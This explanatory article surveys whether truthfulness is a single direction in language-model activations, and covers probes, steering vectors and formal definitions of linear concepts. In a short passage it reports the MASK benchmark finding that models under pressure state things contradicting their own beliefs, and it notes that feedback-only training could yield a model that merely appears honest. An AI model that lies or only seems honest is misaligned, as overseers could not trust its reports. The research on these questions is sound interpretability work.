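# Are concepts such as truthfulness single directions in language model activations, and what follows for steering?

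## Activations, directions and steering vectors

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers and processes them layer by layer to predict what text comes next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these internal computations, have often reported that a human concept, such as sentiment or whether a statement is true, corresponds to a single direction in the space of those numbers. If a concept is a direction, simple arithmetic is enough to detect it. An engineer can also try to change the model's behaviour by pushing the numbers along that direction, which is called steering. Other researchers find that truthfulness has several parts, in which case pushing along a single direction may have the wrong effect on some inputs.

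### How a model turns text into vectors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The model picks a word, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In practice, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of the book's examples splits the German word *Trägheit* into three tokens.

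The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same wherever the token occurs, apart from information about position. The embedding alone can't capture meaning, because "bank" has the same one whether the sentence is about money or a pond. Transformers, the standard design for large language models, therefore pass the vectors through a stack of blocks that revise them using the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put the usual number of blocks at 12 to 96 or more.

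Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer. The attention layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each of them a weight, and brings over a weighted sum of information from their vectors. This is how an earlier "pond" can affect the vector for "bank". The feedforward layer then transforms each token's vector separately.

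Both layers work by addition. They read from a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and add their output back into it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have contributed:

$$h^{(\ell)} = e + \sum_{k \le \ell} o^{(k)}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $o^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $k$. The vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at a given layer and token is an activation. It has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

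Because the stream is a sum, a vector added by an experimenter reaches later layers in the same way as one added by an earlier layer. The stream also has no special coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the seventeenth, to represent truth. Researchers look instead for a direction, which is a line through activation space given by a vector whose length they ignore. Several directions together define a subspace, which contains every point that can be reached by combining them. For example, two different directions define a plane.

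### Reading a direction and pushing along it

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and a researcher wanted to find a direction for true statements. The researcher collects contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that ideally differ only in the concept under study, and records the activation at the last token of each input. The values below are invented.

| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (2, 1) |
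|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (5, 1) | 11 |
| Tokyo is in France | (3, 1) | 7 |

The difference of means is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones: (4, 2.5) − (2, 1.5) = (2, 1). Averaging the differences within the pairs, which are (2, 2) and (2, 0), gives the same vector. For $N$ pairs the formula is

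$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations with and without the concept.

We read the concept from an activation by taking its dot product with $v$, which means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For "Paris is in France", the dot product is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. Both true statements score above 8 and both false ones score below it, although neither coordinate alone separates true from false.

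A linear probe is a classifier of this form, with a weight for each coordinate and a threshold. Researchers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, and more than one set of weights can work. In the table, the weights (1, 1) with a threshold of 5 also classify all four statements correctly, though they point about 18 degrees away from (2, 1). High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a probe's weights give *the* direction for a concept. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and both vectors here would score 1.

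Steering uses the same vector in the other direction, from the researcher into the model. While the model runs, the researcher replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is now a steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Take a new activation, (2, 1), which scores 5 and so falls on the false side. At strength 1 it becomes (4, 2) and scores 10. At strength 2 it becomes (6, 3) and scores 15, further out than any true statement in the sample, and later layers have to work with a vector unlike those they normally receive.

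The shift is the same for every input. In the example, the Paris pair differs by (2, 2) and the Tokyo pair by (2, 0), so their average, (2, 1), matches neither. Adding it to the false Paris statement gives (3, 3), while the true one is at (3, 4). This error is small enough to be harmless. But if the two differences had been (2, 2) and (−2, −2), their average would have been zero, and steering would have had no effect even though each pair had a clear difference.

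### From word analogies to steering vectors

The idea that directions in a vector space can represent meaning is older than large language models. It became famous through word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) described the best-known example, in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "Queen". In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) characterised each relation between words by a vector offset specific to that relation.

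The evidence from word analogies is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), reversing an analogy changed accuracy substantially, even though the offset was the same both ways. Success on plurals might show only that a noun's plural lies near its singular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one style of analogy test and under 30% on a larger benchmark. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test flawed but found that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) dropped the assumption of parallel offsets and required only that a flat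 boundary separate the two groups of words, which was enough to recover relations. So a relation can be linearly readable even if no single offset takes every word to its partner. The debate over truth involves the same distinction between reading a concept and shifting it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its influential general form: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with intensities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, and each further feature adds a similar term. The paper's main argument was that a typical layer starts with a linear operation, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature is stored as a direction.

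A network can even store more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, since activating one feature looks like slightly activating others. Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a great deal for a concept as loosely defined as truthfulness.

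"The linear representation hypothesis" is now the usual name for the family of claims that models encode concepts linearly, most often as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces the term "steering vector" to work that he and colleagues published in 2022, where it meant a vector that makes an unmodified model reproduce one particular sentence. They also subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones and added the result at different strengths. At strengths of 0.5 and 1, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" came out unchanged, and at 1.5 the desserts became "very tasty". The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needed only the difference between the activations for one pair of prompts, such as "love"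 and "hate".

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair was a multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one copy and "B" in the other, so the copies differed in a single token. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt, and found that large multiples of it made the text worse. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) still computes its vectors with the same average. The main alternative, which *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) discusses alongside it, is to train a probe and use its weights as the steering vector.

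### Three things called truthfulness

Truth here is a property of a statement that the model reads. For example, "Tokyo is in France" is false whoever types it. The model's own answer is correct if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true.

The truth of a statement, the correctness of an answer and the honesty of that answer can easily differ. Suppose a user asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a common misconception, and the model answers yes. The answer is incorrect, but it is still honest if the model internally represents the claim as true. It is dishonest if the model represents the claim as false and agrees because the user seems to want agreement. A model that rejects the claim gives a correct answer about a false statement, so directions for "this statement is false" and "my answer is wrong" would give opposite readings.

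*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It takes a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, then puts the model under pressure to state something else. Accuracy is how well the beliefs match the facts, and a lie is a statement meant to convince someone of something that contradicts the model's belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), whereas honesty tended to fall (−0.60). *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines a further complication, which is that a model playing a historical figure may voice beliefs that differ from what it internally treats as true.

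There is a theoretical reason to look for honesty inside the model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when the feedback is never wrong. A system could learn to give the answers human evaluators would judge true, and it would look exactly like an honest one during training.

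Much of the debate relies on one test, TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories including health, law and finance, to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers to which a model assigns high probability because people often write them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They tested an initial set of questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not filter. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses a multiple-choice version of the test, with questions such as whether tap water is safe to drink.

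In 2021, the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, but Ren and colleagues report that even larger models have since reversed that trend.

TruthfulQA measures correctness, but Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, and a steering vector that made a model decline every question would earn a perfect truthfulness score. They score informativeness separately for this reason. The test also does not isolate honesty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) emphasises that a model can be confident in the wrong answer on misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA, so signals taken from its output reflect its belief and miss the error.

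### One direction or several

A concept's valuation is the value or values it takes on a given input. A concept is atomic if a single direction is enough to read its value, and composite, or non-atomic, if specifying it requires two or more atomic concepts. Is truthfulness atomic or composite?

Negated statements make it harder to tell whether a vector tracks truth. "Tokyo is in France" is false and "Tokyo is not in France" is true, but both mention the same city and country. A vector built only from statements without "not" might track which places belong together instead of truth, and would then get the negated statement wrong. Whether a statement is affirmative or negated is called its polarity. A vector may also depend on subject matter. A domain-general direction separates true from false across many kinds of statement, while a domain-specific one works only within one subject, such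 as geography or arithmetic.

Steering with a single vector shifts the activations for every input in the same way. If the model represents truth along different directions for different inputs, a shift that corrects one answer can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Given assumptions about how a model encodes a concept, we can work out in theory what adding a single vector can do, but real models may not meet those assumptions. Lee and colleagues stress that the best-known derivations of linear structure apply only to a model's last layer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues got their strongest steering effects in the smaller Llama 2 model around layer 13 of 32.

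Researchers who train a model from scratch control its training data. They can change one feature of the text and check whether a truth direction still forms, which can reveal why it forms. The models are small and the text is often artificial, so applying the results to commercial systems requires further argument.

Probing works on existing models and takes little compute, but it shows only that information is linearly readable at some layer for some dataset. Later layers may not use that information. Results also depend on how the data is labelled. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A failed probe for truth might likewise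 reflect a bad choice of labels.

Erasure changes the activations so that a linear probe can no longer detect the concept. If removing one direction reduces every new linear probe to chance accuracy, that direction carried all the linearly readable information about the concept in the dataset. If a new probe still succeeds, more directions remain. Repeating the removal gives a count of the directions, though the count may include some that merely correlate with truth and that the model never uses.

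Only an intervention such as steering directly tests whether a direction affects the model's behavior. But a vector may raise a truthfulness score by making the model more cautious, or fail to raise it because it was added at the wrong layer or strength.

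## Formal definitions of a concept in activation space

Whether truthfulness is a single direction depends on what it means for a concept to be a direction. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and evidence that settles the question under one may not settle it under another.

### All features or only some

Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature a neural network uses is a direction in its activation space, while under the weak form only some features are. Lee and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Smith (2024), list counterexamples to the strong form. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, can store a token's position in concentric shells, and transformers represent the days of the week on a circle.

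The weak form has the opposite problem. It claims only that some features are directions, so almost nothing could refute it. Its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of them. Finding a direction for one feature also tells us little about another, even when the two share a name. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" and a direction for gender bias in sentences about nurses are both called gender, but they concern different inputs. The weak form could be true whether or not truthfulness is a direction, so a useful definition has to apply to one concept at a time.

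### Directions from pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a final activation $\lambda(x)$. Every word $y$ in the vocabulary also has an output vector $\gamma(y)$, and the model sets the probability of the next word by

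$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\big)$$

A larger dot product means a more probable word. Dividing the probabilities of two words and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^{\top}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

The model's log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore a linear function of the activation, with weights given by the difference between the two words' output vectors.

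In this framework, a concept is anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues consider only concepts with two values and put the values in order, such as male⇒female, so that the sign of a vector has a meaning. They specify a concept using pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman". Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Language and gender are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, since a word can't take every combination of the two.

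Park and colleagues identified three notions of linear representation in earlier work. The subspace notion is that the difference between the two words in a pair points in the same direction for every pair that varies the concept. The measurement notion is that a linear probe can predict the concept's probability from the activation. The intervention notion is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing others.

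They proved that these notions are connected. Suppose the pair differences for a concept $W$ all point along one vector $\bar\gamma_W$. By the formula above, $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a probe for every pair, up to a positive scaling that depends on the pair. A vector built from word pairs also avoids a problem with probes fitted to labelled text, which is that a probe for French could pick up gender as well if most of the French text in the dataset were about men.

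Steering needs a second vector, $\bar\lambda_W$, which lives among the activations. Adding $c\bar\lambda_W$ to an activation changes the log-odds between two words by $c$ times the dot product of $\bar\lambda_W$ with the difference of their output vectors. A good steering vector must therefore satisfy

$$\bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_W > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\lambda_W^{\top}\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

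for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. The first condition makes "queen" more likely relative to "king". The second keeps the odds of "roi" against "king" where they were. Nothing here requires $\bar\lambda_W$ and $\bar\gamma_W$ to point the same way.

To get one from the other, Park and colleagues needed an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors into a number that fixes lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the simplest example, but training gives no reason to prefer it. One can replace every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, and all the model's predictions stay the same while the angles between concept vectors change. Park and colleagues instead looked for an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a *causal inner product*. They assumed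 that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the value of a separable one. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, hardly helps one guess whether it refers to a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they picked the simplest:

$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'$$

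Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The steering vector is then $\bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$.

Tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 covered 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical relations and translations. Each concept was represented by pairs of words. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than the differences for random word pairs did. A steering test applied a gender vector to the prompt "Long live the", whose most likely next word was "king". At strength 0.1, "Queen" became the most likely next word, and by 0.3 "king" had left the top five, which now included "lady" and "woman". The vector did not change the odds of "King" against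 "king".

### What the word-pair framework leaves out

The softmax formula covers only the last layer. In one study that Lee and colleagues review, which covered truthfulness, refusal and other behaviours, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Similar results are common, and nobody has yet explained why these methods work best at layers the formula doesn't cover.

The word pairs cause a more serious difficulty for truthfulness. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that each concept needs pairs of single tokens, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, gives the example of "king" and "queen", which could represent a difference in gender, first letter or playing-card rank. It also notes that it is unclear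 how to define truthfulness this way at all. Park and colleagues assume that the output word reveals the value of the concept, but "France" completes a true statement after "Paris is in" and a false one after "Tokyo is in". Asking the model to answer "True" or "False" supplies a word pair, but the resulting vector concerns which of the two words the model writes next.

The critique mainly targets the finding that separable concepts come out nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors in $n$ dimensions have a cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) that averages zero and typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The Gemma model used in the follow-up work has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical difference is about 0.02, and almost any two unrelated vectors will look perpendicular. Multiplying by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ strengthens this effect by spreading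 the vocabulary's vectors apart. With this inner product, even joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

This undermines perpendicularity as evidence that the causal inner product reflects meaning. It does not affect the measurement result, which depends only on the softmax formula, or the experiment that turned "king" into "queen".

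### A change of coordinates separates probes from steering vectors

The distinction between $\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\lambda_W$ also appears outside the last layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector is a displacement (the difference between two activations), while a probe is a functional (a rule that takes an activation and returns a number). Software stores both as lists of the same length, so they are easy to confuse.

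Suppose we change the coordinates of the activations to $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Differences between activations change in the same way, so a steering vector $v$ becomes $v' = Av$. For a probe to give the same scores, its weights $w$ must become $w' = A^{-\top}w$.

The invented activations from the introduction show what can go wrong. In the original coordinates, the vector (2, 1) was both the difference of means and a good probe. Now measure the second coordinate in units a third as large, so that its numbers triple:

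$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix},\qquad v' = A\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad w' = A^{-\top}\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

| Statement | Truth | New activation | Score with w′ = (2, 1/3) | Score with v′ = (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 12) | 10 | 42 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (1, 6) | 4 | 20 |
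| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (5, 3) | 11 | 19 |
| Tokyo is in France | false | (3, 3) | 7 | 15 |

The converted probe gives the same scores as before. The difference of means is still the correct average displacement from false to true, but when used as a probe it now ranks the false "Paris is in Japan" above the true "Tokyo is in Japan". Using the probe weights as a displacement also fails, because adding (2, 1/3) in the new coordinates is the same as adding (2, 1/9) in the old ones, which barely changes the second coordinate.

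If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$, so probes and displacements transform in the same way. They transform differently if $A$ stretches the coordinates. Yao and colleagues proved that the only rule for converting probes into displacements that works in all coordinate systems is the trivial one that sends every probe to zero. Any other conversion requires an inner product, and the causal inner product is one candidate. On this view, the dispute over perpendicular concepts is about which inner product a researcher is justified in using.

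The problem is easy to see in an attention head. A head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the angles between keys can change a great deal. A claim about those angles could therefore be true of one set of weights and false of another that produces the same outputs.

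Steering strengths are similarly ambiguous. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, even though activations grow longer in later layers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, the vectors kept the lengths that resulted from the chosen prompts, so a strength of 2 means different things in the two papers.

Yao and colleagues accept the possible objection that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and that its geometry is a fact about that model. They add that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry stays the same across training runs, and that researchers rarely do this.

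### Storing a feature and reading it out

Even with the coordinates fixed, the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis accordingly. *Linear representation* is the sum from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a representation vector $a_i$ for each feature. *Linear accessibility* means that for each feature there is a probe vector $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation returns the feature's value, within a small error:

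$$h = \sum_i z_i a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_i^{\top}h \approx z_i$$

Their illustration has two features, whether a text is about a cat and whether it is happy. With invented numbers, the representation vectors are $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. A happy text without a cat has the activation (1, 1). Its dot product with $a_{\text{cat}}$ is 1, which wrongly indicates a cat. The probe vectors $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ avoid this error because each is perpendicular to the *other* feature's representation vector. For this text, they give 0 for cat and 1 for happiness. For a text about a happy cat, which has the activation (2, 1), they both give 1.

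Adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and does not change the happiness reading. Adding the probe vector $b_{\text{cat}}$ instead raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happiness reading by 1. A perfect probe's vector can therefore have side effects when used for steering. The activations of two texts that differ only in the cat differ by exactly $a_{\text{cat}}$, which is an argument for building steering vectors from well-matched contrast pairs.

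The distinction also affects how many features a layer can hold. Suppose a model has $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2\log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of features in a text therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions linear probes need, instead of doubling them. For a fixed $k$, the number of possible features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading is compatible with a great deal of superposition.

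They also constructed cases in which a feature's representation and probe vectors are almost perpendicular, while the representation vectors of different features are almost parallel. These cases require long vectors, because if all the vectors have lengths near 1 and the errors are small, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

Researchers sometimes compare truth directions by the angle between them. Given this result, a wide angle between a trained probe and a difference of means does not prove that the model has two truth features, since both vectors could belong to the same feature.

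### What a testable claim has to fix

Lee and colleagues propose a definition intended to be narrow enough to falsify. A claim must specify the model, the location in it, the feature, the distribution of inputs, and whether the claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use.

For formation, let $h(x)$ be the activation at the chosen location, $y(x)$ the correct label, and $\ell$ a measure of error. The model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ with

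$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\; y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

In words, some linear readout has an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance the researcher sets in advance. To claim that the model uses the feature, the researcher must also specify an intervention on the representation and show that it changes the model's output as a change in the feature itself would.

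A formation claim about truth might be that a linear probe on the last token's activations in layer 13 of a given model classifies affirmative statements about cities as true or false with at most 5% error. One experiment could refute this claim, and it implies nothing about negated statements, other layers or the model's own answers.

This definition lets researchers choose the tolerance, so they can reach different conclusions about whether the same feature is linearly represented. It also allows $W$ to have several rows, so a feature that takes several directions can still count as linearly represented. The claim that truth is *one* direction also requires that a single row be enough.

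### Concepts as matrices

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, build the number of dimensions into the definition. They assume that each piece of data $X$ has an underlying vector $Z$, with $X = f(Z)$. The function $f$ can be as nonlinear as one likes, provided it is differentiable and never maps two vectors to the same data. A concept is a linear map, written as a matrix $A$, and a valuation is a vector $b$. The data satisfies the concept with that valuation if

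$$AZ = b$$

A concept is atomic, or an atom, when $A$ has only one row, $a$. Inputs with the same valuation then lie on a flat surface perpendicular to $a$, and different valuations give parallel surfaces. If truth is atomic, true statements lie on one of these surfaces and false statements on another. Rajendran and colleagues give "small dark red objects" as an example of a two-dimensional concept. One row of $A$ measures redness, which should be high, and the other measures size, which should be low.

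Real examples of a concept rarely satisfy $AZ = b$ exactly, so the definition allows noise. A dataset for a concept is a sample of the data points for which a noisy measurement of $AZ$ equals $b$.

Their main theorem concerns identifiability, or whether the data determine the concepts. To identify $n$ atoms, the theorem requires at least $n+1$ datasets that each select for some of the atoms, plus one unselected dataset. Under mild conditions, these $n+2$ datasets are enough. Any other set of concepts that fits them then matches the true set, except possibly in the order of the atoms and the zero point and scale of each.

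The reason for $n+1$ is visible in the formula for the noise, which they take to be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Selecting for atom $i$ at value $b_i$ multiplies the probability density of $Z$ by a factor proportional to $\exp(-(b_i - a_i^{\top}Z)^2/2\sigma^2)$. If a dataset selects for the atoms in a set $S$, the logarithm of its density relative to the unselected data is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\left(-\frac{(a_i^{\top}Z)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{b_i\,(a_i^{\top}Z)}{\sigma^2}\right)+\text{constant}$$

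With $n$ suitably varied datasets, one can separate the $n$ quadratic terms. With one more dataset, one can find a weighted sum in which all the quadratic terms cancel. The theorem requires every atom's linear term to remain in that sum. It also requires the atoms to be linearly independent and, for any two atoms, a dataset that selects for the first but not the second.

In earlier theory, the goal was to recover all of $Z$, which required about as many datasets as $Z$ has dimensions. For five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, the number of datasets needed falls from about 1,000 to seven. In tests on artificial data with up to four concepts, the learned values explained 94–99% of the variance in the true values.

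If truthfulness had two atoms, the theorem would require three selected datasets and an unselected one, and some of the selected datasets would have to select for one atom while leaving the other free. A researcher who collects only true statements and false statements has two selected datasets, and both may select for both atoms. The theorem then does not guarantee that the atoms can be told apart, though it does not prove that they can't be. For large language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the training data are varied enough to meet their conditions, and in their account of steering they treat truthfulness as a single atom for simplicity.

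### Features that do not split

A matrix with two rows counts as one concept of dimension two even if the rows are unrelated. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test for multi-dimensional features. A feature fails this test if it is *reducible*, meaning that some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that belong to features that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent. If size and colour are independent, "small dark red" splits into two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds might be features that never occur together, with one direction per breed.

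The days of the week don't split into independent coordinates. If day $k$ is at the point $(\cos(2\pi k/7),\, \sin(2\pi k/7))$ on a circle, then knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, however the circle is rotated.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors with similar directions and scored each group by how hard it was to split. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the groups that formed circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000.

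The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the token for the starting day, they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt that starts on the other day.

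The circle lies in a plane, so the feature is linear in that it occupies a subspace, but no single direction captures it. Moving from each day to the next takes a different displacement, and the seven displacements add up to zero, so a difference of means for "one day later" would be the zero vector. A linear probe can still tell Monday from the other six days, because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the rest.

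Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this kind and don't know why. They showed that irreducible features exist in language models and matter for some tasks, but this gives little reason to expect truthfulness to be one of them.

### Hierarchies, cones and half-spaces

Other definitions change the shape of a concept as well as its dimension. Many concepts have no natural opposite. A word can be about an animal, for example, but there is no single contrasting category. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and co-authors therefore gave each such concept a vector whose length matters, where their earlier work had used only a direction. A set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish then forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one vector at each corner. For a *hierarchy*, in which one concept contains another,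 they proved relations such as

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})$$

The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the "animal" vector, so a word's representation can move toward "mammal" without changing how strongly it represents "animal". "The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" reports that over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, fit this geometry in Gemma and Llama 3.

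*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that meaningless categories also satisfy the theorem. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. We call a, b and c "bleggs", and say that a is a kind of blegg called a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of its members, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theorem requires. In real models the token vectors are only nearly perpendicular, so the relation holds approximately. The paper also found the same geometry with random, untrained output vectors. This geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the categories.

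A *cone* is the set of all combinations of some given vectors with no negative coefficients. For example, the cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper right quarter of the plane. The cone of a single vector is a ray. Park and colleagues used rays for binary concepts because a ray keeps male⇒female distinct from female⇒male. A *concept cone* has several dimensions, and every direction inside it produces the same behaviour. Yao and colleagues discuss the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described for refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. If a concept is a cone, a steering vector that works may not be the only one. Unlike a subspace, a cone need not contain the opposite of each of its vectors, so the definition doesn't guarantee that steering in the opposite direction works.

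Composite concepts can also be regions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats each binary attribute as a direction, where moving along one direction leaves the probabilities of the other attributes unchanged. A threshold on a direction divides the space into two half-spaces, one where the attribute is present and one where it is absent. A concept that requires several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces. For example, an answer that is both truthful and informative, as required in TruthfulQA, would lie in the intersection of two half-spaces.

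Concepts of this sort form a *lattice*. They are ordered by inclusion, since requiring more attributes gives a smaller region. Any two concepts have a largest concept contained in both, which requires all the attributes of each, and a smallest concept containing both, which requires only the attributes they share.

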